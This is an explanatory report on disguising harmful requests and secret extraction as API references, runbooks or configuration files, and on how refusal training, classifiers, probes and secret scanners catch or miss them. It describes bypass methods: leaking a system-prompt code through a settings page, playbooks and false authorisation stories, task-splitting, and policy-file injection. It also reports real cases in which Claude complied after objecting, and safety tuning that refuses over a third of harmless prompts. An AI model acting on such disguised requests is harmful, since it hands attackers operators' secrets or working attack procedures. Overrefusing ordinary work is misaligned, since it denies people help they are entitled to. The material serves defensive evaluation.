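# Harmful instructions and credentials disguised as technical documentation, and how safeguards detect them

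## What documentation-style disguise is and which safeguards it meets

Companies that deploy language models add safeguards meant to keep certain material out of the replies, such as directions for making a weapon or the password to a database. One way people try to get this material is to ask for a technical document that would be incomplete without it. This is called documentation-style framing, which means presenting a request, or asking for an answer, in the form of a technical document such as an API reference, a runbook or a configuration file.

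### The documents, and why models write them all day

An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls through which one program uses another. An API reference lists those calls with their options, limits and error messages. According to Diátaxis' *Reference*, part of a guide to technical writing, such a text should only describe, and should do so neutrally, completely and in standard patterns, with short examples of use.

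A runbook is a step-by-step procedure that staff follow for a routine task or an incident. The template in Amazon Web Services' *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023) has fields for the desired outcome, tools, special permissions and an emergency contact, followed by numbered steps. The document's worked example is a retailer that changes the structure of its database with every software release. Incident teams also keep playbooks. According to AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues*, staff use a playbook to find the cause of a problem and a runbook to fix it.

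A configuration snippet is a few lines from a settings file, typically with a name and a value on each line. *III. Config*, one of the Twelve-Factor App's rules for building web applications, defines configuration as everything likely to vary between deployments of a program, including credentials for outside services. A reader of a configuration file therefore expects to find a credential there, or at least a placeholder for one.

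All three follow fixed patterns, which language models handle well, and demand is large. In Google's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025), 90% of respondents reported using AI at work, and about 64% of those who write documentation used AI for it. ADMIN Magazine's *Sonar Survey Shows How Developers Rank AI’s Effectiveness* (2026) reports 74% for the same task, and developers rated AI as more effective at documentation than at the other five tasks listed. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so its survey calls for some caution. Stack Overflow (2025) found more reluctance, with 39% of developers not planning to use AI to document code and 40% not planning to use it for other documentation. Even by the lowest of these figures, a request for a runbook is ordinary, and an operator who blocked the documentation format itself would block a good part of the work that customers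 pay for.

### What people seek, and by which route

Operational instructions are specific enough for someone to carry out, unlike general explanations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) drew this line for chemical weapons when they built safeguards at the AI company Anthropic. Their rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but prohibit explaining how to purify restricted ones. They reason that non-experts cannot spot mistakes, so they gain real capability only from detailed, correct and specific answers to most of the questions that come up along the way.

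Such directions fit naturally in a runbook, and procedures are common in the test sets that researchers use for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards). In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) sorted 322 requests from five such sets by intent and found that 94.7% were for a procedure. They had picked those requests because the answers consisted of ordered steps, which raises the figure. In the wider sample of 807 answers, 39.9% had that structure.

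The other target is credentials, or secrets, which are values that grant access, such as API keys, passwords, tokens and private keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how models get access to them. A user pastes a key into a chat, or a developer writes one into a tool's settings or into the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives with every conversation). A live credential usually comes from text supplied after the model went into service, by someone who could have left the credential out, whereas hazardous procedures mostly come from the model's training.

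On the direct route to either target, the user wants the material and simply asks for the document. The indirect route needs an agent, meaning a model that can use tools to open files, search a mailbox or send messages. An outsider plants an instruction in a document that the agent will later read, so that the agent acts on it against its user's interest. When the text is meant to override the model's instructions, security guidance calls these two routes direct and indirect prompt injection. The difference affects where safeguards are needed, because on the indirect route the user's own message is innocent and checking it won't reveal the attack.

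### Form and encoding

Documentation-style framing changes a text's form but leaves it readable. For example, "The shop opens at nine" and the settings line `opening_time: 09:00` state the same fact, and anyone can read both. Translation into French also keeps a text readable, since a French speaker or a classifier that handles French can still understand it.

Encoding replaces the characters themselves. Base64, a common scheme for sending data through systems that accept only plain text, turns "hello" into `aGVsbG8=`, which people can't read at a glance and a search for "hello" won't match. But encoded text is conspicuous, and models sometimes encode it incorrectly. Under the grading notes in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a paper on measuring jailbreaks, graders should heavily mark down a long unreadable string that does not decode, because it is useless to the user.

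Coded messages and documentation-style disguise call for different defences. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier that checks incoming requests to block attempts to set up a code between user and model, because a check that reads only the answer would lack the key. Every safeguard can read a configuration file without a key, but judging whether its contents are harmful is difficult.

### One request through the safeguards

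For example, an online furniture shop might put a discount override code, `SOFA-40-EXAMPLE`, in its support assistant's system prompt. The assistant can apply the code when a manager approves a refund, but the prompt forbids revealing it. A customer then asks for a reference page on the checkout's discount settings. The request is harmless in itself, but a complete page would have a line for the override code.

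Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, is the first safeguard because the developer does it before the shop rents the model. It takes effect as the model writes, when the model has the whole context available, including the system prompt, the code, the ban and the customer's message. Other safeguards in the chain may have less context. But the developer's training examples cannot have included this shop's code, so its protection depends on one sentence in the system prompt. A model may follow that sentence when a customer asks for the code outright but still fill in the code when the customer asks for a settings page.

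An input check screens the message before the model answers. This is usually a content classifier, or guard model, which is a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on examples that a language model generated from written rules on permitted and restricted content. If the shop's classifier receives only the customer's message, its input is a polite request about discount settings that doesn't contain the code. The shop's own web developer might send the same words, so "allowed" is a reasonable label. A message that demanded the override code by name would be easier to stop, if the shop had added that subject to the classifier's rules.

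Then the model generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and many products display the text as it appears. Sharma and colleagues designed their output classifier for this. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. The early sentences of a long procedure give some warning, but a discount code is only a few tokens long and can be fully displayed before the cut. In an early trial, a fault in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Such a delay would have let an entire discount code through, though a long procedure cut off at that point might still lack essential steps.

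The output check comes in two versions. An output classifier reads only the model's answer, in this case a documentation page with a line such as `discount_override: SOFA-40-EXAMPLE`. Documentation is full of sample values, and the classifier cannot tell from the text whether this code works, has expired or never existed. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request that produced it. It can detect that someone in a customer chat asked for internal settings and received them with the values filled in, which is a reason for suspicion. However, it cannot match the value to the shop's secret unless the shop also passes it the system prompt.

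The last safeguard is secret scanning, which automatically searches text for strings that look like credentials. Many services issue keys that start with the same characters, and a scanner can recognise those without understanding the page around them. Kenney and colleagues, who searched for leaked keys by their typical openings while testing their own company's credential store, list as a limitation of their study that pattern-based detection can miss formats it has no pattern for. The furniture shop made up its own discount code, so a scanner with only standard patterns would miss it. If the shop adds the exact string to the scanner's list, the scanner can easily detect the code in the settings page, where its characters are unchanged, but it would not match an encoded copy.

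### What counts as success, and as an error

An attempt succeeds when the answer contains usable content, whatever its tone. If the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't share our override code, SOFA-40-EXAMPLE, with customers," it has leaked the code while sounding like it refused. The attempt fails if the assistant cheerfully writes a full settings page with an invented code, because the customer gets nothing that works, though the assistant should still have declined.

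Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with a stock refusal phrase, according to Mu (2026) in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. But an answer without a refusal can still be useless, and a harmful answer can be written in neutral language, as technical documents usually are. Under the StrongREJECT notes, graders should disregard disclaimers unless they affect the content. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an answer counts only if it contains explicit malicious content that meaningfully advances the harm, and a mere promise of help does not count.

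Wu and colleagues use the strictest measure. They require the answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to act on, and they check the steps against web searches. In three of four public test sets, between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers that earlier labels had counted as successes failed this measure. They would keep the looser measures too, since answering a request that the model should refuse violates its policy even if the answer is wrong. An assessor should probably record both. The stricter measure is easy to apply to credentials, because the shop can compare the string in the answer with the real code. Checking a chemical procedure takes an expert, or a search for evidence on every step.

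Safeguards and graders make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that a check flags as harmful, such as a settings page with a dummy code. A false negative is a harmful item that the check lets through, such as a settings page with a live code. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses.

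Overall accuracy can hide both kinds of error. In one of the sets Mu used, human annotators judged 73 of 330 answers to be successful jailbreaks. A grader that marked every answer as a failed jailbreak would be right 78% of the time but would miss every successful one, a false negative rate of 100%.

When bad requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged requests are legitimate. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 requests for technical documents in a day and ten of them seek something forbidden. A check with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% would stop nine of the ten, but it would also stop about 100 legitimate requests, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Sharma and colleagues reported that the version of their classifiers built for everyday use raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 in every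 10,000 requests. An operator can lower the threshold to catch the tenth request, but will then block more legitimate ones.

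## Why a model may write in a document what it refuses in conversation

The furniture shop's assistant might refuse to name the discount code in a chat and then fill it in on a settings page. Investigators have recorded similar cases, with much more at stake, in which a model dropped its objections. Several things changed at once in each case, so it is unclear whether the form of the text was the cause.

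### The intrusion into Mexican government agencies

From December 2025 until early 2026, an attacker used Claude, Anthropic's language model, against the networks of Mexican government agencies. Most public information about the attack comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that found the attacker's conversations with Claude while looking for traces of recent attacks. According to Claims Journal, which reported Gambit's first findings, the attacker presented the work as part of a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. Claude objected when the attacker added rules about deleting logs and command history. In the transcript that Gambit supplied, Claude called such rules red flags and pointed out that honest bounty hunters have to document what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook. Gambit says that this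 got the work past Claude's safeguards, and that the attacker then stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

Other sources explain the change differently. An Anthropic representative said that the attacker kept probing until the safeguards failed, and that Claude still refused some demands during the campaign. SC Media attributes the change to a claim of authorised security research, and Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, also writes that the attacker presented the actions as authorised. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) emphasises that the attacker's reference material was stored in a project configuration file, so it was already loaded at the start of every later session.

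These explanations are compatible, so the case can't settle the question. The playbook was a document, but it was also long and detailed, it followed a false claim of authorisation and many failed attempts, and it apparently stayed in place between sessions. The playbook may also have left out the order to delete logs. If so, Claude was answering a different request, and the form of the text may have had nothing to do with the outcome.

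Some of the facts are also disputed. Gambit published its findings alongside news of $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Paganini counted ten agencies and a financial institution. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*, which covers Gambit's later and fuller report, gives nine agencies and a single attacker. Check Point Research also gives nine agencies, and counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands carried out by the AI over 34 sessions.

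Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and said that it feeds examples of such misuse back into Claude. It also said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, includes probes (a type of built-in detector) that can disrupt misuse. The attacker also consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules, while Gambit says that ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks. Both statements can be true if the attacker also sent requests that looked harmless on their own.

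### A configuration file in an extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how an earlier criminal, whom the company tracks as GTG-2002, used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand ransoms. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month. The operating instructions were in a project configuration file, which Claude Code uses as a guide to how the user wants it to respond. The file contained methods, priorities and a cover story that the user was testing network security under official support contracts.

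Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and stresses that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions during the operation, such as which data to take. It does not claim that the file stopped the model from refusing, and its account does not compare the file with the same instructions typed into a chat. In response to the operation, Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method, and gave partners technical indicators so that they could look for the same activity.

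Repetition alone could explain much of the compliance in cases like these. Suppose a model refuses a certain request nine times out of ten. If a file brings that request into 34 separate sessions, and each session is independent, the chance that the model complies at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁴, or about 97%. This calculation is the same whether the text is a numbered runbook or a rambling letter.

The cover story is a separate problem. It is plausible because companies do hire people to attack their systems, and those people write runbooks. A model that accepts a false story is mistaken about the user, and it might have made the same mistake if told that story in conversation.

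### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, Claude refused a blunt request but helped with another version of it. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, an Iranian group building malware and fake login pages, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the group divided the work into smaller tasks. In another case, GTG-34007, two units linked to Iranian security agencies were building surveillance systems. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for the software that made the profiling possible.

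Here, too, the content of the request changed along with its form. A request to debug a browser extension contains less evidence of harm than a request to profile dissidents, and a model that sees only the extension may have no reason to refuse. The example closest to a change in wording alone comes from a Russian-run influence operation in the Central African Republic. Its operator used Claude to score the work of local radio staff, partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. Anthropic describes this in one sentence and provides no transcript, so it is weak evidence at most.

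Anthropic also found that several influence operations kept their doctrine in Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks) and reused it almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that shared files let people produce content without coordinating with one another or even knowing one another. Ordinary software teams keep standing instructions for the same reason, so such a file is weak evidence of disguise, even though it resembles documentation-style framing.

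The misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case on its Fable or Mythos-class models, involving illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers). It says Mythos has extra safeguards against harmful cyber work. The lack of other known cases is encouraging, but it does not show how often these models refuse, because investigators can count only the misuse they discover. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic reports that it used the findings to update its classifiers and widen its probes, so it evidently does not rely on refusals alone.

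### What refusal training may have taught

Developers usually train a model to refuse by first having it imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and then rewarding the better replies it writes itself. If most of the harmful requests in this training are questions and demands in ordinary language, the model may learn to associate refusal with that language. A half-finished configuration file with the same harmful purpose looks more like the technical text on which the model learned to be helpful.

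The evidence for this explanation is indirect. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026), which tests whether models will produce misleading arguments on request, cites work by Xue and colleagues that traces uneven refusals to "triggers", surface wording that a model learns to treat as a sign of danger during safety training. If this explanation is right, the model should miss harmful requests that lack the triggers and refuse harmless ones that contain them. An assessor who finds only the first kind of error should look for another cause.

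A better-documented explanation concerns the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, each in a base version and a version with safety training. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then looked at how far safety training had changed each model's predictions at each position in a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for position *k* is

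D(k) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here *v* runs over every token that could come next, and *p(v)* and *q(v)* are the probabilities that the trained and base models give it after the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. If the two models give every token the same probability, D(k) is zero. The researchers found that D(k) was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

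In a second experiment, the base Llama model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made its answers begin with a refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Training can therefore get most of the desired behaviour by changing only the opening of a reply, and ordinary methods do little to change what comes after it. People who write example replies don't write answers that begin harmfully and then stop. In the reward stage, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

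This would matter for documents because of how they begin. A chat reply can naturally open with "I'm sorry", but an API reference starts with a heading, and a configuration file starts with a comment or a setting. An answer that has started that way may already be past the point where such a model decides to refuse. Qi and colleagues did not test technical documents, so applying their findings here is an inference. The models they tested are also small and more than two years old.

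Their remedy is still relevant. They added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training to later parts of the answer and often made the models more robust against common attacks. In the furniture shop example, a model with this skill would write the settings page but leave out the value after `discount_override:`. A model that can refuse only at the start must either reject a legitimate request for documentation or leak the code further down.

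### Purposes that the model has to infer

To complete a document, a model has to gather values from different places, put them in order and keep to a format. Some researchers suspect that this work leaves the model less capacity to recognise what the finished text is for.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to harmful aims when a text states them outright and when it only implies them. The researchers tested 15 models on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They kept the final question the same and varied the surrounding text from nothing to 64,000 tokens. An automatic judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it fulfilled the harmful aim. The safety ratio is the share of answers that scored below 5. This is a generous measure, since a nearly complete answer still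 counts as safe.

When the text stated the aim, the average safety ratio was 100% without surrounding text and 95% at the greatest length. When the models had to infer the aim, the ratios were 55% and 42%. Longer surrounding text therefore lowered the ratio in both cases, but most of the gap between the two cases was already there without any surrounding text.

To check whether the models had simply failed to work out what the text implied, Fu and colleagues built harmless versions with the same structure. In the most demanding version at 64,000 tokens, the open model GPT-oss-20b worked out every harmless aim correctly, but its safety ratio for the harmful ones was only 40%. The model could evidently infer the aim, so the failure was in how it responded to what it inferred.

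The larger model, GPT-oss-120b, was safer when it reasoned more before answering. At 64,000 tokens, its safety ratio was 12% on a low reasoning setting, 40% on medium and 63% on high. Fu and colleagues also read the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b on texts of 16,000 tokens. On the low setting, 72.7% of its answers carried out the task without any sign that it had recognised the harm, compared with 13.0% on the high setting. In another 10.0% of answers on the high setting, the model gave a warning but still complied. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that doing the task and recognising harm may compete for a limited amount of reasoning. They add that their analysis is observational, so better recognition may not be the only reason for the improvement.

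The study used surrounding text from books, so it does not measure the effect of a runbook's layout. It is still relevant to documentation requests because they often leave the sensitive part unstated, as the furniture shop's customer did with the override code. The divided-up work in the GTG-30006 case is somewhat similar, but a single session there might not have contained enough information for anyone to infer the purpose.

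Fu and colleagues then tested whether stronger safety training closes the gap. They compared a small open reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions that other researchers had trained further for safety, using methods called SafePATH and STAR-1. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that each version refused.

| Model | Safety ratio, aim stated | Safety ratio, aim implied | Harmless prompts refused |
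|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both versions look perfect on stated aims, so a developer who tested only those would think the tuning had worked. On implied aims, SafePATH failed in nearly one case out of five and STAR-1 in almost half. Both versions also refused more than a third of the harmless prompts. These came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts are designed to resemble dangerous ones, so the rate on everyday traffic would be lower. But technical documentation is full of harmless uses of words like "kill", "inject" and "exploit", so a model tuned this way is likely to refuse some harmless requests from an operator's customers who want runbooks. The trigger explanation also predicts this combination of errors.

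### Text that looks like a rule

Configuration files and policies tell software what to do, and a model might mistake text formatted like one for an instruction from someone entitled to give it. AI companies have written rules against this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

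*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rule on structured text from the first version of the spec, from 2024. By default, the model must assume that quoted text, text in YAML, JSON or XML (three common formats for structured data), file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data. It must treat any instructions inside them as information. In the February 2025 version, untrusted data ranks below every level of instruction and the model ignores it by default, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* still uses the chain of command to settle conflicts, and warns that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

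Under rules like these, text gains no authority from its format, so a block of JSON that declares the safety rules suspended does not suspend them. In 2025, however, the security firm HiddenLayer claimed that text resembling a policy file could override refusals in models from all the major developers, according to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*.

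Coding agents make the rule harder to apply, because users write configuration files for the agent to follow. The GTG-2002 file was one of these. Claude does not run under OpenAI's rules, but by their logic such a file has at most the user's authority, because the user wrote it, and the company's ban on extortion outranks it. The cover story in the file is only the user's claim. A file planted by an outsider should have even less authority.

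However, confusion about authority can explain only requests in which the incoming text imitates a policy or a settings file. The furniture shop's customer asks for a settings page in an ordinary sentence. A model that fills in the code has failed to apply the operator's ban to one line of a document the customer was otherwise entitled to request, rather than mistaken anyone's authority.

### A paired test of form

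An assessor can test whether form alone matters by writing each request in two versions and comparing how often the model refuses them. One version is an ordinary message, and the other asks for the same item as part of a technical document. Everything else must match, including the stated purpose, any claims about who is asking, the system prompt and, as far as possible, the length. The assessor runs each version several times, because a model can answer the same request differently, and uses a fresh session each time so that nothing carries over.

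The furniture shop example shows how easily a comparison between chat and document requests can mislead. Suppose an assessor puts a dummy code in the system prompt, then asks for the code by name in the chat version and for "the checkout settings" in the document version. If the document version leaks the code more often, that proves little about the effect of the document form, because only the chat request named the code. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that naming it or only implying it can make a large difference. In a fair comparison, both versions name the code or neither does.

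The request may look like a document, or the user may ask in plain words for a document as the answer. Varying the form of both the request and the answer gives four versions of each item, which lets the assessor see where a weakness lies. If refusals drop only when the request looks like a configuration file, confusion about authority is a plausible cause. If they drop only when the answer has to be a document, the result would better fit the finding about first words.

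Here is an invented result for 200 restricted items, with one answer per version to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Refused as a document | Answered as a document |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in conversation | 140 | 30 |
| Answered in conversation | 6 | 24 |

The model refused 170 of the 200 items in conversation (85%) and 146 as documents (73%), a difference of 12 percentage points. The outcome was the same in both forms for 164 items. Of the other 36, the model refused 30 only in conversation and 6 only as documents, which accounts for the whole difference: (30 − 6) / 200 = 12%. The 95% margin of error is a little under 6 points either way, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The six items refused only as documents are also worth reading, since they may contain words that trigger a refusal only in a technical setting.

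Answers are still graded on content, not tone, so a settings page with the code left blank counts as a refusal. The test should also include matching harmless requests in both forms. Otherwise, a developer could close the 12-point gap by making the model refuse documentation requests in general, which would appear to be an improvement.

### What DeflectBench measured

Kanke's benchmark is close to this design, but on a low-stakes subject. Kanke asked models to deflect 80 claims, from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat", with a misleading style of argument, such as attacking the speaker or changing the subject. The same claims appear in seven framings. Kanke ran four models from 2026 five times on each combination, with no system prompt, and collected 23,990 valid answers. Two smaller models graded the answers and weren't shown which model or prompt had produced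 them. The two graders agreed on whether an answer was a refusal 98.9% of the time, but nobody has checked their grades against human judgment.

The table gives refusal rates in per cent for the main framings.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, for a political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
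| Same, with stated intent to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Teaching example for debate students | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Technique not named | 67.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Technique not named, for a political campaign | 72.0 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The framing raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the same claims from zero to nearly 100%. The choice of claim had little effect. Averaged over models and prompts, refusal rates ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3% across claims. Kanke concludes that refusal depends on surface features of the request.

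The figures can be read more charitably. The harm in these requests lies in the misleading argument and in what someone will do with it, and a dishonest reply about Lake Baikal is about as dishonest as one about the Electoral College, so it is not very surprising that the claims made little difference. Someone who announces an intention to manipulate people gives the model relevant information, and it is sensible for the model to refuse more often in response. The teaching example changed the answers as well as the refusal rate. Between 89.2% and 99.1% of the answers, depending on the model, included the name of the trick they demonstrated, which is what a debate student needs. But anyone can easily delete the name, and the argument works just as well without it.

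The plain request and the campaign version are the most informative comparison in the table because they differ only by one sentence about the user's purpose. That sentence raised refusals by about 48 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67 points for GPT-5.5. When the request did not name a technique, the same sentence added 89 points for GPT-5.5 but fewer than 5 for Claude. The effect depends so much on the rest of the request that it is hard to summarise in one number, and an assessor who tests a single wording of each form could easily get a misleading result.

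None of this isolates the effect of the documentation format because, as Kanke points out, the framings change the role, the output format, the naming of a target and the stated intent all at once. The benchmark does show that a model's refusal rate depends on the whole request, and that the topic alone may be a poor predictor of it. A high refusal rate on plainly worded requests is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse to write runbooks on the same subject.

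### Differences between models

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused requests in Kanke's test. In a paired test, the difference between their refusal rates in conversation and in documents would be close to zero. The same would be true of a model that refused every restricted request in both forms. The two refusal rates should therefore be reported with the difference, because the difference alone can't distinguish a model with no protection from a very good one.

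Claude and GPT-5.5 overlapped somewhat in what they refused. Their refusal rates across combinations of claim and prompt had a correlation of 0.68, while the correlation for every other pair of models was below 0.13. An operator who uses one to back up the other should expect some shared blind spots, including the teaching frame.

Newer models were not always safer in the long-context study either. At 64,000 tokens, the safety ratio averaged over the three kinds of implied aim rose from 16% for GPT-4.1 to 78% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 22% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 71%, higher than the larger Sonnet 4.5 at 52%. An operator who moves to a new model should therefore repeat the paired test, because a newer or larger model will not necessarily refuse in a document what it refuses in conversation.

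## Why content classifiers misjudge reframed text

When a model includes something in a document that should have been left out, content classifiers are the next chance to stop it. They can misread a harmful text and give it a low score, or give it a fairly high score that is still below the operator's threshold. The operator sets that threshold based on how many false alarms it can accept, and ordinary documentation has a large effect on the number of false alarms.

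### From text to score to decision

Many guard models are language models that respond to a text with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain how to turn that word into a score. Just before it writes, the model has a number (a logit) for every token it could write next. The score uses only the logits of the two labels:

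p(unsafe) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here *a* is the logit for "unsafe" and *b* is the logit for "safe". Suppose the furniture shop's classifier reads the settings page with the discount code and gives it logits of 1 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe". The score is 2.7 / (2.7 + 20.1), or about 0.12. The system flags any text that scores above the threshold, so it would let this page through at a threshold of 0.5 and flag it at 0.1.

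Running a second language model on every exchange takes a lot of compute. A probe takes less, because it is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model already handling the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers also combined a probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system allows requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. It needed the language model for only 8% of requests and made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

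A score of 0.12 does not necessarily mean a 12% chance of harm. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public test sets and measured the average gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right. The smallest average gap was 14.4 percentage points for classifying requests (WildGuard) and 11.4 for classifying answers (MD-Judge). Several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, an operator who moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 changes few decisions, and a threshold low enough to catch a harmful document that scored 0.01 would flag too many harmless ones.

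### False alarms and the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so developers tend to decide what false positive rate they can tolerate and accept the detection rate that results. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 follow-up to Anthropic's first system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose thresholds at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they chose thresholds. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a more formal method that caps the share of legitimate items a system flags, provided future traffic resembles the sample used to set the threshold. The method does not guarantee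 what share of harmful items the system catches.

Computer security has long had the problem that most flags can be wrong when harm is rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem for software that monitors networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software can perform. To see why in a larger example, suppose a language model service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

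- Harmful exchanges caught: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Raising recall to 100% would add only ten correct flags and raise precision to about 9%. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, less than a tenth of its original value.

Test results can hide this problem. On a test set where half the items are harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial moderation service, therefore also gives precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of items are harmful. Even 1% is a hundred times the share in the example.

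The right threshold also depends on how much is screened and what happens after a flag. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for malicious software packages. On PyPI, the public library of Python packages, a false positive rate of 0.1% produced about two false alarms a day. A company that screened only the packages it used could accept a rate of 10%, because that meant 1.24 false alarms a day, which an engineer could check in minutes. When a chat service blocks automatically, no engineer checks the flag, so each false alarm leaves a user without an answer.

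### Why abundant documentation makes strictness costly

Technical text seems to produce more false alarms than everyday conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that their first classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. At the same level of protection, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, so the researchers think the errors come mainly from a limited understanding of the subject. False alarms are also a problem in computer security, where, according to Kramár and colleagues, harmful requests closely resemble common requests for help with defence and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that its main probes, using thresholds set on other data, blocked most of the harmless requests that matched harmful ones in topic.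 Some alternative classifiers blocked fewer of these harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

Coding agents can load skill files, which are written instructions for a particular task. *SkillGate* (2026) compares scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files. Two scanners that look for security-related vocabulary flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of them. The paper's own scanner, which adds a language model to judge whether a suspicious passage is a threat, flagged 1.13%. Most of these false alarms came from Base64 text in code examples and API documentation. Another scanner flagged 0.73%, mainly because it rarely flagged anything. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) recommends checking that a flagged passage actually shows the suspected behaviour and distinguishing attacks from poor documentation.

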